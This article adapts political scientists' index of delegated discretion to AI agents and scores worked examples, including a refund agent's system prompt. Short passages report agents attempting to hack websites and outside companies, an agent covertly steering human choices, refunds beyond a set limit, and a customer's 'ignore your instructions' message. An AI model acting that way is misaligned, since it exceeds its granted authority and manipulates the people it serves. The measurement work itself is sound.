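# Measuring the discretion given to AI agents with political-science indices of delegated authority

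## What discretion means for a government agency and for an AI agent

Discretion is the range of choices an agent may make without breaking its instructions or exceeding its authority. Political scientists use the term mainly for government agencies, which carry out laws that rarely settle every detail. Since the late 1990s they have measured discretion by counting the clauses in a statute that give an agency a choice and weighing them against the restrictions the legislature attached. AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The instructions people write for them also leave choices open, and researchers could in principle count them in a similar way.

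Suppose Congress passes a law that directs an agency to set a safe limit for benzene, a toxic chemical, in workplace air, and to hold a public hearing before it issues the limit. Suppose the owner of an online shop sets up an AI agent to handle customer refunds. Her instructions let it refund up to $100 on its own but require it to send her larger claims and log every payment. *Delegation* is giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. Congress and the shop owner are each a *principal*, the person or body that delegates. The hearing, the $100 ceiling, and the log are *constraints*. An agent's *discretion* is whatever the principal has left open within the constraints. For example, the agency can set the limit at one part per million or five, and the AI agent can pay a $40 claim on a late return in full, pay half of it, or turn it down.

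*The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) uses benzene regulation to illustrate the low end of the scale of discretion. If Congress had written a benzene limit of one part per million into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor would have had little choice but to apply it, and the courts would have overturned any other figure. When an agency has no discretion, Congress makes the policy alone. Many laws leave more discretion. Congress might let an agency set farm price supports anywhere between sixty and ninety percent of a benchmark price, and the shop owner's ceiling sets a range in the same way.

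McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, whose work Epstein and O'Halloran discuss, equated an agency's discretion with whatever it could do without some political coalition reversing it. Epstein and O'Halloran answer that Congress often sets tighter limits in the law itself. The two definitions give different answers when, for example, an AI agent issues a $130 refund that its instruction does not allow, and the shop owner notices but doesn't bother to reverse it. The refund is within the agent's discretion under the first definition but outside it under the second. Scores built from texts measure discretion in the second sense.

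Researchers on AI agents have begun to define the same idea as a set. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope" as D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}. A is the set of all actions the agent could take, and the four conditions concern the action's meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure behind it and the institution's rules. Inside D the agent may act alone, at the edge it must ask, and outside it must escalate or hold back. Software often has to infer these conditions from ordinary language, so a second version of the definition admits an action only when the probability that it meets all four reaches a threshold. That threshold never falls as the action grows more serious. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) also includes a corrector in its definition of a delegation, who reviews some of the agent's output and fixes it. Nobody can list every member of D for a real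 refund desk, which is one reason to count clauses instead.

### Why principals delegate, and what they risk

Legislatures delegate because agencies know more and legislators have little time. Agency experts can run tests and gather data in a way that the 535 members of Congress and their staff cannot. They can also adjust a rule when conditions change. Epstein and O'Halloran liken the choice to a firm's decision to make a part or buy it. They expect Congress to delegate airline safety, which takes technical knowledge and earns politicians little credit, and to keep control of tax policy, where a targeted tax break pleases an organized group.

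The risk is that an agency will use its discretion to pursue its own policy preferences, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. The House, the Senate and the President must all agree to pass a new law reversing the agency, so it can move policy some way toward its own preference before all three would want to stop it. Congress can impose procedures in advance, monitor the agency afterward, or wait for affected groups to complain. These measures cannot eliminate drift, because the expertise that made the agency worth using also makes its work hard to check.

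The shop owner has the same reasons. She saves hours, and the agent may know every supplier's return policy better than she does. For her, drift would mean an agent that refunds too freely, perhaps because its training rewarded pleasing the customer. In February, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) judged that most AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, meaning no goals they would pursue against their users' instructions, though they may still go wrong in other ways. By November, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) could cite agents that had tried to hack government websites and outside companies, in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. A principal can count such behavior as drift without settling whether the agent has an agenda.

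### Where the agency analogy holds and where it strains

Several legal scholars have applied the comparison to AI. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds the same two problems in both settings. The agent knows more than its overseers, and its preferences may differ from theirs. Administrative law, which governs agencies, offers some tools. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be very clear when it delegates a major question. Courts that cannot judge whether a benzene limit is scientifically right can still check that the agency gave its true reasons and considered the evidence. Caputo would, for example, let an AI system research the risk threshold at which a company must test its models, while an accountable human accepts or rejects the result. He calls the analysis preliminary and says that in many areas the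 law does not fit.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) applies to AI the same preference for procedure that agencies themselves use. Courts would verify how an agency developed and deployed a system without ruling on whether the system's conclusions are correct. This might only add paperwork, and the article acknowledges that its proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the models.

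The analogy is strongest when the principal is writing the instructions, because no principal can foresee every case. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction leaves open whether any platform will do, when the agent must seek consent, and whether it may pass work to other agents. A statute that requires a "safe" limit leaves similar questions open.

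The comparison between an agency and an AI agent is weaker once the agent is at work. An agency has long-term staff, with careers and professional reputations that legislators can appeal to or threaten. The company behind an AI agent may replace the underlying model within months, so the refund desk can behave differently even if nobody has changed its instructions. For related reasons, Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. The legal definition of agency also fits AI agents poorly, since it describes one person acting for another by mutual assent.

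Courts can also review an agency's decisions. If the benzene limit exceeds what the statute permits, an affected firm can sue. The refund agent has no such standing reviewer unless its owner arranges one. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that the precedents judges set build up case by case, which leaves time for correction, whereas a choice built into an AI model can repeat across millions of interactions as soon as the model goes into use. Many agents can already be at work within a single firm. Pistillo and colleagues cite a count by the AI company Anthropic of roughly 30,000 agents doing its research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026.

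An agency and an AI agent also differ in who their principals are. The agency answers to one Congress through one statute, while an AI agent works under its developer's training, a business's standing instructions and a user's request, and its copies may together serve millions of users. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) adds the people who approve the agent's objective and those who control the records it consults to learn whether it has authority to act, and notes that this power is often spread among engineers, buyers and vendors. Because a model such as Claude or GPT has no single amount of discretion, discretion has to be measured for a particular grant from a particular principal under particular settings.

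### Capability, autonomy and influence are different things

Capability is what an agent can do if nobody stops it. The shop owner might run her refund desk on a model that could rewrite the shop's accounting software, and its discretion would still end at $100. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that capability and discretion differ in use. An outside evaluator had estimated that one of the company's models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's coding product, the model worked for only about 42 minutes before stopping, even at the 99.9th percentile. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly, since one measures how hard a task is for a human and the other how long the software ran. It concludes only that people grant models less latitude than the models can handle.

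*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy, in the sense used here, as the extent to which designers build an agent to act without user involvement. It treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from capability. Autonomy can also vary independently of discretion. An agent that spends all night converting files by a fixed rule has a great deal of autonomy and almost no discretion, while one that drafts the terms of a settlement from scratch for a lawyer to approve has a great deal of discretion and almost no autonomy.

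Influence is harder to measure, and a text-based score will miss much of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may have technical access beyond its authorization, or may sway the person who has the right to decide. Economists similarly distinguish between formal and real authority, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI: a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. In a trial reported by Pistillo and colleagues, participants had the formal right to choose, but 86% of the time they chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favor.

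### Designed and actual discretion

Political scientists distinguish *designed discretion*, which is what the written grant and its settings allow, from *actual discretion*, which is what the agent has in practice, given oversight and habit. Gastinger and Heldt (2022), in *Measuring actual discretion of the European Commission*, turn an index that scholars had used to measure designed discretion into a guide for investigating actual discretion. They argue that computers can now score the Commission's designed discretion accurately enough for scholars to focus on its actual discretion.

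An agent's actual discretion can be greater or less than its formal discretion. If the shop owner approves every claim over $100 within two seconds of seeing it, the agent's actual discretion extends well beyond the $100 ceiling. If she watches the screen and cancels half the small refunds, the agent has less discretion than the ceiling allows. Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the first case deserves more attention. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from them that humans review less than 0.01% of what the companies' internal agents do.

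### Why anyone wants the number

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most far-reaching reason. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers who are also customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, some of whom can refuse an order. As AI systems take over that work, the need weakens, and human influence could shrink even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys. Competition drives the process, since firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not. Among other measures, the paper calls for tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises.

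A good reply is that a principal who can take authority back may gain influence by delegating it. The shop owner who stops reading refund claims has more time for the decisions she cares about, and she can lower the refund ceiling at any time. Epstein and O'Halloran see congressional delegation in much the same way, with legislators adjusting how much authority they delegate as conditions change. Kulveit and colleagues allow for something similar when they propose AI delegates that advocate for people's interests, though they list as an open question how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a separate criticism, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress.

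Much depends on whether the delegated authority can still be revoked in practice. A shop that no longer employs anyone who knows how to judge a refund still has the right to take that job back from an AI agent, but may be unable to do so. A discretion score cannot show this on its own, but it can show whether agents are being given more authority and whether constraints are keeping pace. Impressions of such trends are unreliable. Epstein and O'Halloran found that average discretion in major laws drifted downward between 1947 and 1992, although critics had long feared that Congress was giving away more and more power.

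### What exists so far

As of December 2026, no published index appears to score the authority given to AI agents the way political scientists score the authority that statutes give to government agencies. The method is standard in political science. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2024) write that practically all political-science work on the subject takes its definitions of discretion, delegation and constraint from Epstein and O'Halloran. The closest existing measures for AI agents each cover something related but different.

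The newest proposal is the Handoff report from Pistillo and colleagues, which would have AI companies disclose how autonomously agents carry out each category of research task, how much computing power agents may use at their own discretion, and which decisions the company reserves for humans. These disclosures are for AI research and would be reported separately, not combined into a score that a shop and a laboratory could both use.

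Buyl and colleagues come closest in vocabulary. They study the annotators, human or automated, who judge which of two AI responses is better, and ask how much latitude a set of principles leaves them. If at least one principle favors one response and none favors the other, the principles form a consensus and the annotator has no legitimate choice. If the principles conflict, or none favors either response, the annotator must use discretion. The study used 21 principles and had an AI model judge separately which response each one favored. Where there was a consensus, human annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases in one well-known dataset and 14.4% in another. This measures how judges of AI output use their latitude, but we can learn little from it about what a principal has authorized an agent to do.

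Other work scores the agent's conduct or its software. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether models know when to ask before acting. The three models tested were right at least 97% of the time when a written rule settled the matter, and the gaps appeared when the delegation was ambiguous. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores autonomy by inspecting the code that runs an agent, while Anthropic has had its Claude model rate the autonomy of individual actions from 1 to 10. *The Authority Resolution Framework* proposes a composite score for the distance between documented and lived authority, with zero for an exact match. None of them counts what the shop owner's instruction grants and forbids to produce a figure that can be compared from year to year.

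## How Epstein and O'Halloran score a statute

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran scored 257 major laws that the US Congress passed between 1947 and 1992. They calculated the share of each law's provisions that give the executive branch a choice, then lowered that share according to how many kinds of restriction the law contains. The result is the discretion index, d, which runs from 0 (no discretion) to 1.

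### The laws and their provisions

Epstein and O'Halloran started with the political scientist David Mayhew's list of 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990. Mayhew had compiled it to see whether Congress passes fewer important laws when the two parties share control of the government. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of the next Congress, then removed treaties, constitutional amendments and any law without an adequate summary in Congressional Quarterly, a publication that reports on Congress.

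Coders work from those summaries, not the full statutes. Each summary lists a law's major provisions. A provision is the smallest unit that a coder scores separately, and the laws in the sample have from 1 to 674 of them, with an average of about 45. The coder decides whether each provision gives the executive branch discretionary authority, and on average between 11 and 12 provisions per law do.

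Some provisions are easy to classify. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which is too early for the sample, delegated authority by letting the President cut tariffs by up to 50% without going back to Congress. When Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11% in 1973, officials had no discretion over the size of the increase. Other provisions are less clear, and *Data and Postwar Trends*, the book's chapter on its data, acknowledges that the index relies "to some extent" on individual judgment. To limit this, the book's appendices provide coding rules and a sample coding sheet.

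The coder's decisions give the *delegation ratio*:

r = provisions that delegate ÷ all provisions

A law in which every provision delegates has an r of 1, and a law in which none does has an r of 0.

### The fourteen types of constraint

The coder then goes through the summary again to look for restrictions. Epstein and O'Halloran identified 14 types of restriction that might appear in any law, based on research on congressional oversight and the laws themselves. The coder records only whether each type appears at least once. The table below lists the types from most to least common.

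| Type of constraint | What the coder looks for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | The agency must make rules or decide cases in a set manner, beyond what general administrative law requires | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | The agency must report on its rulemaking | 55% |
| Time limits | Some of the authority expires after a fixed period | 50% |
| Spending limits | The law caps what the agency may spend on an activity, by a sum or a formula | 50% |
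| Exemptions | Some group, product or interest is exempt from part of the regulation for a time | 46% |
| Appointment power limits | The law restricts executive appointments in some way beyond Senate approval | 32% |
| Consultation requirements | The agency must consult some public or private body before it takes final action | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | The law gives people whom the agency's action harms a way to appeal | 26% |
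| Compensations | Some group, industry or state gets extra time or another concession | 16% |
| Legislative veto | Congress can cancel an agency's regulation on its own | 13% |
| Legislative action required | The agency's decision takes effect only if Congress approves | 12% |
| Public hearings | The law explicitly requires them | 12% |
| Executive action required | The agency's decision takes effect only if another agency or the President approves | 11% |
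| Direct oversight | The law has an outside body, such as Congress's auditors, review the agency's work | 7% |

The average law has between four and five of these types, and the most constrained has twelve. Rulemaking requirements are so common that they do little to distinguish laws. They count only if they go beyond the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make rules. The score therefore reflects only the restrictions a law adds to those every agency is already under.

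*Delegating Powers* describes a case that shows how the list might work on a real statute. In 1988 Congress set up a commission to choose military bases for closure. No more than half of its staff could have previously worked for the Defense Department, which a coder would probably mark as an appointment limit. The Secretary of Defense had to accept or reject the commission's whole list, so the statute required executive action. Congress then had 45 working days to pass a resolution blocking the closures. This resembles a legislative veto, but the President could veto the resolution. The coding category covers only vetoes that Congress can use on its own, so a coder would have to decide whether this one counts.

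The same law required each closure to pay for itself within six years. A congressman had asked for this rule to protect a base in his district, where the savings from closure would have taken at least 25 years to cover the cleanup, and the base stayed off the list. None of the 14 types clearly covers such a rule, because most concern the procedure an agency must follow, while this rule limited which bases the commission could choose.

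### The formula

The *constraint variation ratio*, k, is the number of constraint types present divided by 14. Subtracting k from r would be the simplest way to score a law, but it can produce negative scores, which would mean less than no discretion. A law that delegated nothing and contained one reporting requirement would score about -0.07, and the average law in the sample would score slightly below zero.

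Epstein and O'Halloran therefore multiply k by r before they subtract it:

c = k × r

d = r - c = r(1 - k)

Since k cannot be greater than 1, c cannot be greater than r, and d stays between 0 and 1. If a law delegates nothing, its constraints don't affect the score, which makes sense because there is no discretion to restrict. Each type of constraint removes one fourteenth, or about 7%, of whatever the law has delegated.

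They also say the formula has the advantage of putting delegation and constraints into common units, which is harder to accept. Although both are fractions, r is a fraction of a law's provisions and k is a fraction of a checklist. Nothing in the data shows that a public hearing cancels one fourteenth of a grant of authority. If the checklist had 20 types of constraint instead of 14, a law with five of them would have a k of 0.25 instead of 0.36, and its discretion score would rise even though its text had not changed.

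Across the 257 laws, r averages 28.4%, k averages 31.0% and d averages 18.3%. The published table labels the 31.0% as c, but it must be k, because the average c is the difference between 28.4% and 18.3%, or about 10%. Constraints thus remove a little over a third of the delegated total. This share is higher than the average k because laws that delegate more also tend to have more types of constraint. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation between r and k of about 0.33.

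Only nine laws score above 0.5. Epstein and O'Halloran take this, along with the low average of 18%, as evidence that Congress delegates moderately and attaches restrictions when it does. The ranking of laws supports this better than the level of the scores, because statutes are full of fixed sums, bans and benefit rates, and a law can score near 1 only if its summary lists almost none of these. The average does not mean that agencies make 18% of the decisions. The level matters less when comparing laws, as Epstein and O'Halloran do in the regressions that make up much of their work.

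### An invented law

Suppose Congress passes a Workplace Solvents Act, and its summary lists ten major provisions.

| Provision | Delegates? | Type of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Secretary of Labor sets a safe limit for each solvent in workplace air | Yes | |
| 2. The Secretary must hold a public hearing before setting a limit | No | Public hearings |
| 3. The Secretary must report to Congress on each new limit | No | Reporting requirements |
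| 4. The Secretary chooses which industries to inspect first | Yes | |
| 5. The fine for breaking a limit is $5,000 | No | |
| 6. The Secretary may waive the fine for a first offense | Yes | |
| 7. An employer may appeal a fine in federal court | No | Appeals procedures |
| 8. The Secretary may award research grants of up to $20 million a year, for five years | Yes | Spending limits, time limits |
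| 9. Employers must give exposed workers a medical test every year | No | |
| 10. Employers must post a warning sign with fixed wording | No | |

Four of the ten provisions delegate, so r is 0.40. The law contains five types of constraint, so k is 5/14, or about 0.36. The constraint term c is 0.36 × 0.40, or about 0.14. That makes d about 0.26, somewhat above the sample average.

Small changes to the law show what affects the score. If Congress also required a hearing before the Secretary waived a fine, and the coder recorded this without adding a provision, d would stay the same because the law already has one hearing requirement. If Congress instead added to provision 1 a duty to consult trade unions, this sixth type of constraint would lower d to 0.23. If the summary listed ten more provisions like the one on warning signs, r would drop to 0.20 and d to 0.13, half its original value, even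 though the Secretary's powers would be the same.

### The lowest and highest scores

Twenty-five laws in the sample score zero because they delegate nothing. Going by their titles and subjects, fifteen concern taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. Several of these are long, but the coders found no delegation in the 71 major provisions of the Internal Revenue Code of 1954 or the 80 in the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981. Epstein and O'Halloran regard these scores as a check on the measure, since Congress usually writes the details itself on these subjects. Other laws that scored zero did not need an agency to decide anything. One admitted Alaska as a state, and another, with a single major provision, made Martin Luther King Jr.'s birthday a public holiday.

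Many of the high scores are also plausible. The 1958 act that created NASA scores 0.51, and a 1987 law on aid to homeless people scores 0.53. But the two laws with the highest score, 1.00, are much smaller.

One is the *Selective Service Amendment Act of 1969*, on the military draft. Apart from its title, the act is one sentence that repeals a paragraph of an earlier law. In a proclamation reprinted by the website CustomsMobile, President Nixon explained that the repealed paragraph had in effect required the government to draft the oldest eligible men first. He used the repeal to order random selection instead, so the coders were right to see a delegation. If the repeal was the only provision they counted, r was 1/1, and because the text contains no constraints, d was also 1.

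The score describes the amendment fairly, since the amendment only gave the President more choice, but it is a poor measure of his authority over the draft because the rest of the earlier law remained in force. Taken literally, the scores would mean that the one-sentence amendment granted about twice as much discretion as the act that founded NASA.

The other law that scored 1.00 is a 1961 appropriation for Latin America. Voteview, a database of votes in Congress, describes it as $500 million for a program of social and economic cooperation and $100 million for reconstruction in Chile. A score of 1.00 means that the coders recorded no constraints, which is surprising because the two sums look like spending limits. According to Voteview's entry for Senate vote 55 of that Congress, the final version also kept the interest that recipient countries could charge when they re-lent the money within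 those countries' legal limits. Either the Congressional Quarterly summary left these details out or the coders did not think they fit the categories.

Short laws tend to get extreme scores. If a law has one provision, r can only be 0 or 1, so the King holiday law is at one end of the scale and the draft amendment, on that count, is at the other. One doubtful decision by a coder can move such a law across the entire scale, but would change r by only about 0.02 in a law of average length, which has 45 provisions.

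Some of the other high scores fit this explanation. A 1965 law on health research facilities scores 0.93, or 13/14, which is what a law gets when every provision delegates and it has one type of constraint. Scores of 0.79, 0.64 and 0.57 further down the list match 11/14, 9/14 and 8/14. Other combinations could round to the same figures, but the pattern suggests that several of these laws ranked high because their summaries listed only delegations. Anyone who scores short texts should publish the number of provisions next to each score.

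### Assumptions built into the score

The index measures how often a law grants a choice, but captures little of how much room each choice leaves. Every provision has the same weight, so in the invented law, the power to set exposure limits for a whole country counts as much as the power to waive a first fine. The width of each choice makes no difference either, so the farm price range of 60% to 90% counts as one delegation and would still count as one if Congress narrowed it to between 60% and 61%.

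The types of constraint also have equal weight, although they differ greatly in force. A requirement that Congress approve an agency's decision before it takes effect gives Congress the final say, but it lowers the score by the same amount as a duty to report, which leaves the decision with the agency. An exemption for one industry also lowers the score by that amount, though the agency may remain free to regulate every other industry as it likes.

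With equal weights, coders don't have to judge which powers and restrictions matter most. If they did, two coders who disagreed would give the same law different scores. In a large sample, some of the errors that equal weights cause may also cancel out. This is less likely if the errors all run in one direction, for example if Congress attaches its strongest restrictions to the laws that grant the most important powers. The index would then understate how tightly Congress controls those laws.

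The formula also counts a constraint against the whole law even if it appears only once, an assumption that later researchers have tested. Because d equals r(1 - k), every delegating provision loses the same fraction of its value, including provisions unrelated to the constraint. In the Workplace Solvents Act, the $20 million cap and the five-year limit concern only research grants, but they also reduce the score for the Secretary's power to set exposure limits. The score can even rise when the Secretary loses a power. If Congress deleted the provision on research grants, three of the remaining nine provisions would delegate and three types of constraint would remain, so the score would rise slightly, from 0.257 to 0.262.

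## Choosing the texts and finding the provisions that leave a choice

Epstein and O'Halloran scored one text per law. An AI agent usually works under several texts at once, written by different people, and these may change from one task to the next. Anyone scoring the agent's discretion must first choose which texts to count, then divide them into provisions and decide which provisions leave the agent a choice.

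### The layers of an agent's instructions

Five kinds of text can play the part of the statute:

- The task request is what someone asks for on one occasion, such as "deal with the claims that came in overnight."
- The configuration file is a standing text that an agent reads before each task. Coding agents, which write and change software, often look for one called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.
- The system prompt is a standing text that the operator, the business that sets up the agent, gives the model before any user's message arrives. The shop owner's refund instructions are a system prompt.
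- The permission settings are software switches that control which tools and data the agent can use.
- The developer's published rules, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), apply to everyone who uses the company's models.

The simplest approach is to code a single layer written by one author. The score then describes what one principal has delegated, and researchers can compare it between shops or between years. Epstein and O'Halloran similarly left out the general restrictions that apply to every federal agency. But coding a single layer can mislead, as when the one-sentence draft amendment scored 1.00 even though the rest of the earlier law stayed in force.

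The alternative is to code the combined text in force, meaning everything that applies to the agent at a given moment. This better reflects what the agent is allowed to do, but outsiders can rarely obtain all of it. Even businesses that build on OpenAI's models may not know about system messages that OpenAI has added. The developer's rules are also long enough to outweigh everything else. Suppose the shop owner's 20 provisions include 8 grants of choice, and the developer's rules add 180 provisions with 45 grants. If she turned half of her grants into fixed rules, her own delegation ratio would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, but the combined ratio would fall only from 0.265 to 0.245.

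For most purposes, it therefore makes sense to score the operator's standing text and record the other layers separately. Permission settings need their own measure because they often don't match the written rules. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, estimates that only about 4% to 16% of the security rules retrieved from 481 CLAUDE.md files had a matching control in the software.

Files with the same author and purpose should count as one text. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 2,388 had both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. In 1,540 of these, CLAUDE.md deferred to AGENTS.md, so scoring the two files separately would often mean counting the same text twice.

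### When the layers conflict

The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and a set of default guidelines. An instruction doesn't apply if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one or if a later message of the same rank replaces it. Coders can exclude such instructions before they count anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer tells a car dealer's agent to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The customer ranks below the dealer, so this message doesn't change the agent's discretion.

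OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a fairly small set of rules that nobody outside the company can override and a larger set of defaults that operators or users can override. A coder who includes the developer's rules should leave out any default that the operator has replaced.

The ranking also depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, its coding agent Codex reads a global file first and then the files of the current project. A guide from the documentation company Mintlify explains that the AGENTS.md file closest to the code being edited takes precedence over the others, and that the user's chat messages override all of them. That order suits a programmer working on her own project, but not a refund desk, where the user is a customer asking for money. Coders should therefore write down each product's order of precedence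 before they start.

Sometimes instruction files differ and no ranking determines which one an agent should follow. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, describe a location-tracking app whose AGENTS.md tells agents to check code formatting with one program, while its CLAUDE.md requires another. They compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic, each pair from two files in one project. In 62 pairs (16.1%), an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed, though no pair was flatly contradictory. Half of the pairs covered different parts of a project, so some of these differences were probably deliberate.

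If an agent reads two conflicting files and nothing ranks them, it has to choose which to follow. Nobody granted it that choice, so a coder should flag the conflict and classify the choice as discretion arising from what the instructions fail to settle, not as granted discretion.

### What real configuration files contain

Most operators keep their system prompts private, but thousands of software projects publish their configuration files for coding agents. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files, written for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, from 1,925 GitHub projects. Two people read a sample of 332 files and recorded which of 16 kinds of content each file contained.

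| Content | Share of files | Content | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | Documentation | 26.8% |
| Implementation details | 70.8% | Debugging | 25.3% |
| Architecture | 68.1% | AI integration | 24.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% | Deployment and operations | 18.4% |
| Build and run | 63.0% | Security | 14.8% |
| System overview | 59.0% | Performance | 14.5% |
| Maintenance | 44.6% | User interface | 8.7% |
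| Configuration and environment | 38.9% | Project management | 5.4% |

These categories sort instructions by topic, so they can't be turned into a discretion score. A section on testing may prescribe an exact command or leave the agent to decide what to test. The category closest to delegation is AI integration, which includes the agent's role and desired behavior, but only about a quarter of the files have it.

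The files are short, with a median of 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex. Zarzycki's median is 818, but he joined each project's files together and studied only popular projects, so his higher median is not evidence that files are growing.

People also keep changing their instruction files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that between 59% and 67% of files, depending on the agent, had more than one saved revision. The typical gap between revisions was about one day for Claude Code and Codex and three for Copilot. Revisions added far more words than they deleted. In Zarzycki's sample, 82% of projects had edited their instructions since creating them. Shanto and colleagues report that 40% of the files whose history they studied had only one recorded change, but their data covers changes submitted by AI agents and would miss many edits by people. Because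 the files change, each score needs a date and a saved copy of the text.

Some evidence suggests that the agents follow these files. In two projects that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined, the share of AI-written lines that broke an indentation rule fell after the rule went into the file, from 61% to 11% in one and from 20% to 8% in the other. Two projects can't establish that adding the rule caused the drop.

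### Dividing the text into provisions

Zarzycki's study uses a good unit of coding, the statement, which a careful reader would sum up as one claim or instruction. He used an AI model to divide files into 341,852 statements, regardless of line breaks. An introductory phrase stays with the list it introduces, while independent rules under one heading count separately. When Zarzycki checked 60 statements himself, he accepted the boundaries of 55.

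How the coder divides the text affects the score. "You may offer a replacement, a repair or store credit" is one provision, because it concerns one decision with three options. A coder who split it into three would count three grants instead of one.

On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and 17.6% are references, such as commands and links. A statement like "we sell handmade ceramics" neither grants nor restricts a choice, so it should be left out of the count. Otherwise an owner could lower her agent's score by telling it more about the shop. If 53 of a file's 100 statements are rules and 10 of those grant a choice, r is 0.19 among the rules but 0.10 among all the statements.

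Some statements of fact work as rules. A refund agent can use "Our return window is 30 days" to decide which returns are late, so the statement counts as a provision if the agent has to apply it. Coders will not always agree about such statements. Even when references were left out, Zarzycki's classification of statements as descriptions or rules matched the AI models' only 82% to 83% of the time.

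### The delegation rule

Epstein and O'Halloran's coding manual explains how to find the provisions in statutes that leave a choice, but no published manual appears to do this for instructions to AI agents. Zarzycki comes closest, with a scale of how binding each instruction is, from mandatory rules to permissions. But a mandatory instruction can still leave a great deal of choice, as when Congress orders an agency to set a safe limit for benzene.

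An adapted rule could count a provision as granting a choice if it gives the agent something to decide, and if two agents could both obey it yet reach outcomes that differ in a way the principal, or someone affected, would care about. The provision would not count if another provision determines the outcome. Under this rule, deciding whether to pay a customer counts as a choice, but choosing the wording of a polite email usually doesn't.

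"Use your judgment on late returns" is clearly a grant of discretion. "Use your judgment" alone also counts as one grant, although it might cover every case the owner forgot to mention. Weighting all grants equally therefore understates the discretion that the broader instruction gives.

The instruction "prefer store credit to cash" grants discretion because the agent decides when to depart from the preference. If the owner had written "give store credit unless the customer asks for cash," the customer would make the choice instead of the agent.

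"Fix the bug" names a result and leaves the method open, so it is a grant unless other instructions prescribe the method. The choice may be tiny. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks the agent to fix a memory leak (a fault that makes a program keep memory it no longer needs), and the agent only has to release one temporary image. A coder who sees only the request cannot know that the choice is so small. Goal-only instructions are therefore worth marking separately, so that others can recalculate r without them.

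"Never refund a gift card" is a constraint and grants no discretion. The agent may still be free to do other things, but that freedom comes from other provisions or from the text's silence. A constraint with an exception can also be a grant. For example, "never refund a gift card unless there is a good reason" leaves the agent to decide what a good reason is. Such cases may be common, since Zarzycki found at least one rule with an exception in 54% of projects.

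### The refund agent's instructions

The shop owner's system prompt, an invented example, opens with three background facts: the shop sells handmade ceramics, most orders arrive within five days, and December is its busiest month. The count includes only the 20 provisions that follow these facts.

| Provision | Grants a choice? |
|---|---|
| 1. You may approve or refuse refund claims of up to $100 on your own. | Yes |
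| 2. Send any claim over $100 to me and wait for my answer. | No |
| 3. Log every payment in the refunds sheet. | No |
| 4. If a return is late, use your judgment: pay in full, pay part or refuse. | Yes |
| 5. If an item arrives broken, refund the full price. | No |
| 6. Ask for a photo of any item that a customer reports as broken. | No |
| 7. Prefer store credit to cash. | Yes |
| 8. Never send a refund to a card other than the one used for the order. | No |
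| 9. You may offer a replacement instead of a refund. | Yes |
| 10. Never refund a gift card. | No |
| 11. If a customer is upset, you may offer up to 10% off their next order. | Yes |
| 12. Reply to every claim within 24 hours. | No |
| 13. Write in the customer's language. | No |
| 14. Sort out delivery problems with the courier. | Yes |
| 15. Never share one customer's details with another. | No |
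| 16. Hold any claim that looks suspicious and tell me why. | Yes |
| 17. The shop pays return postage for faulty items; the customer pays for all others. | No |
| 18. Send me a summary of all refunds every Friday. | No |
| 19. Choose which claims to handle first. | Yes |
| 20. Stop issuing refunds once the day's total reaches $500. | No |

Eight of the 20 provisions grant a choice, so r is 8/20, or 0.40. If the three facts counted as provisions, r would be 8/23, or 0.35. A provision that contains a limit can still be a grant, as provisions 1 and 11 are.

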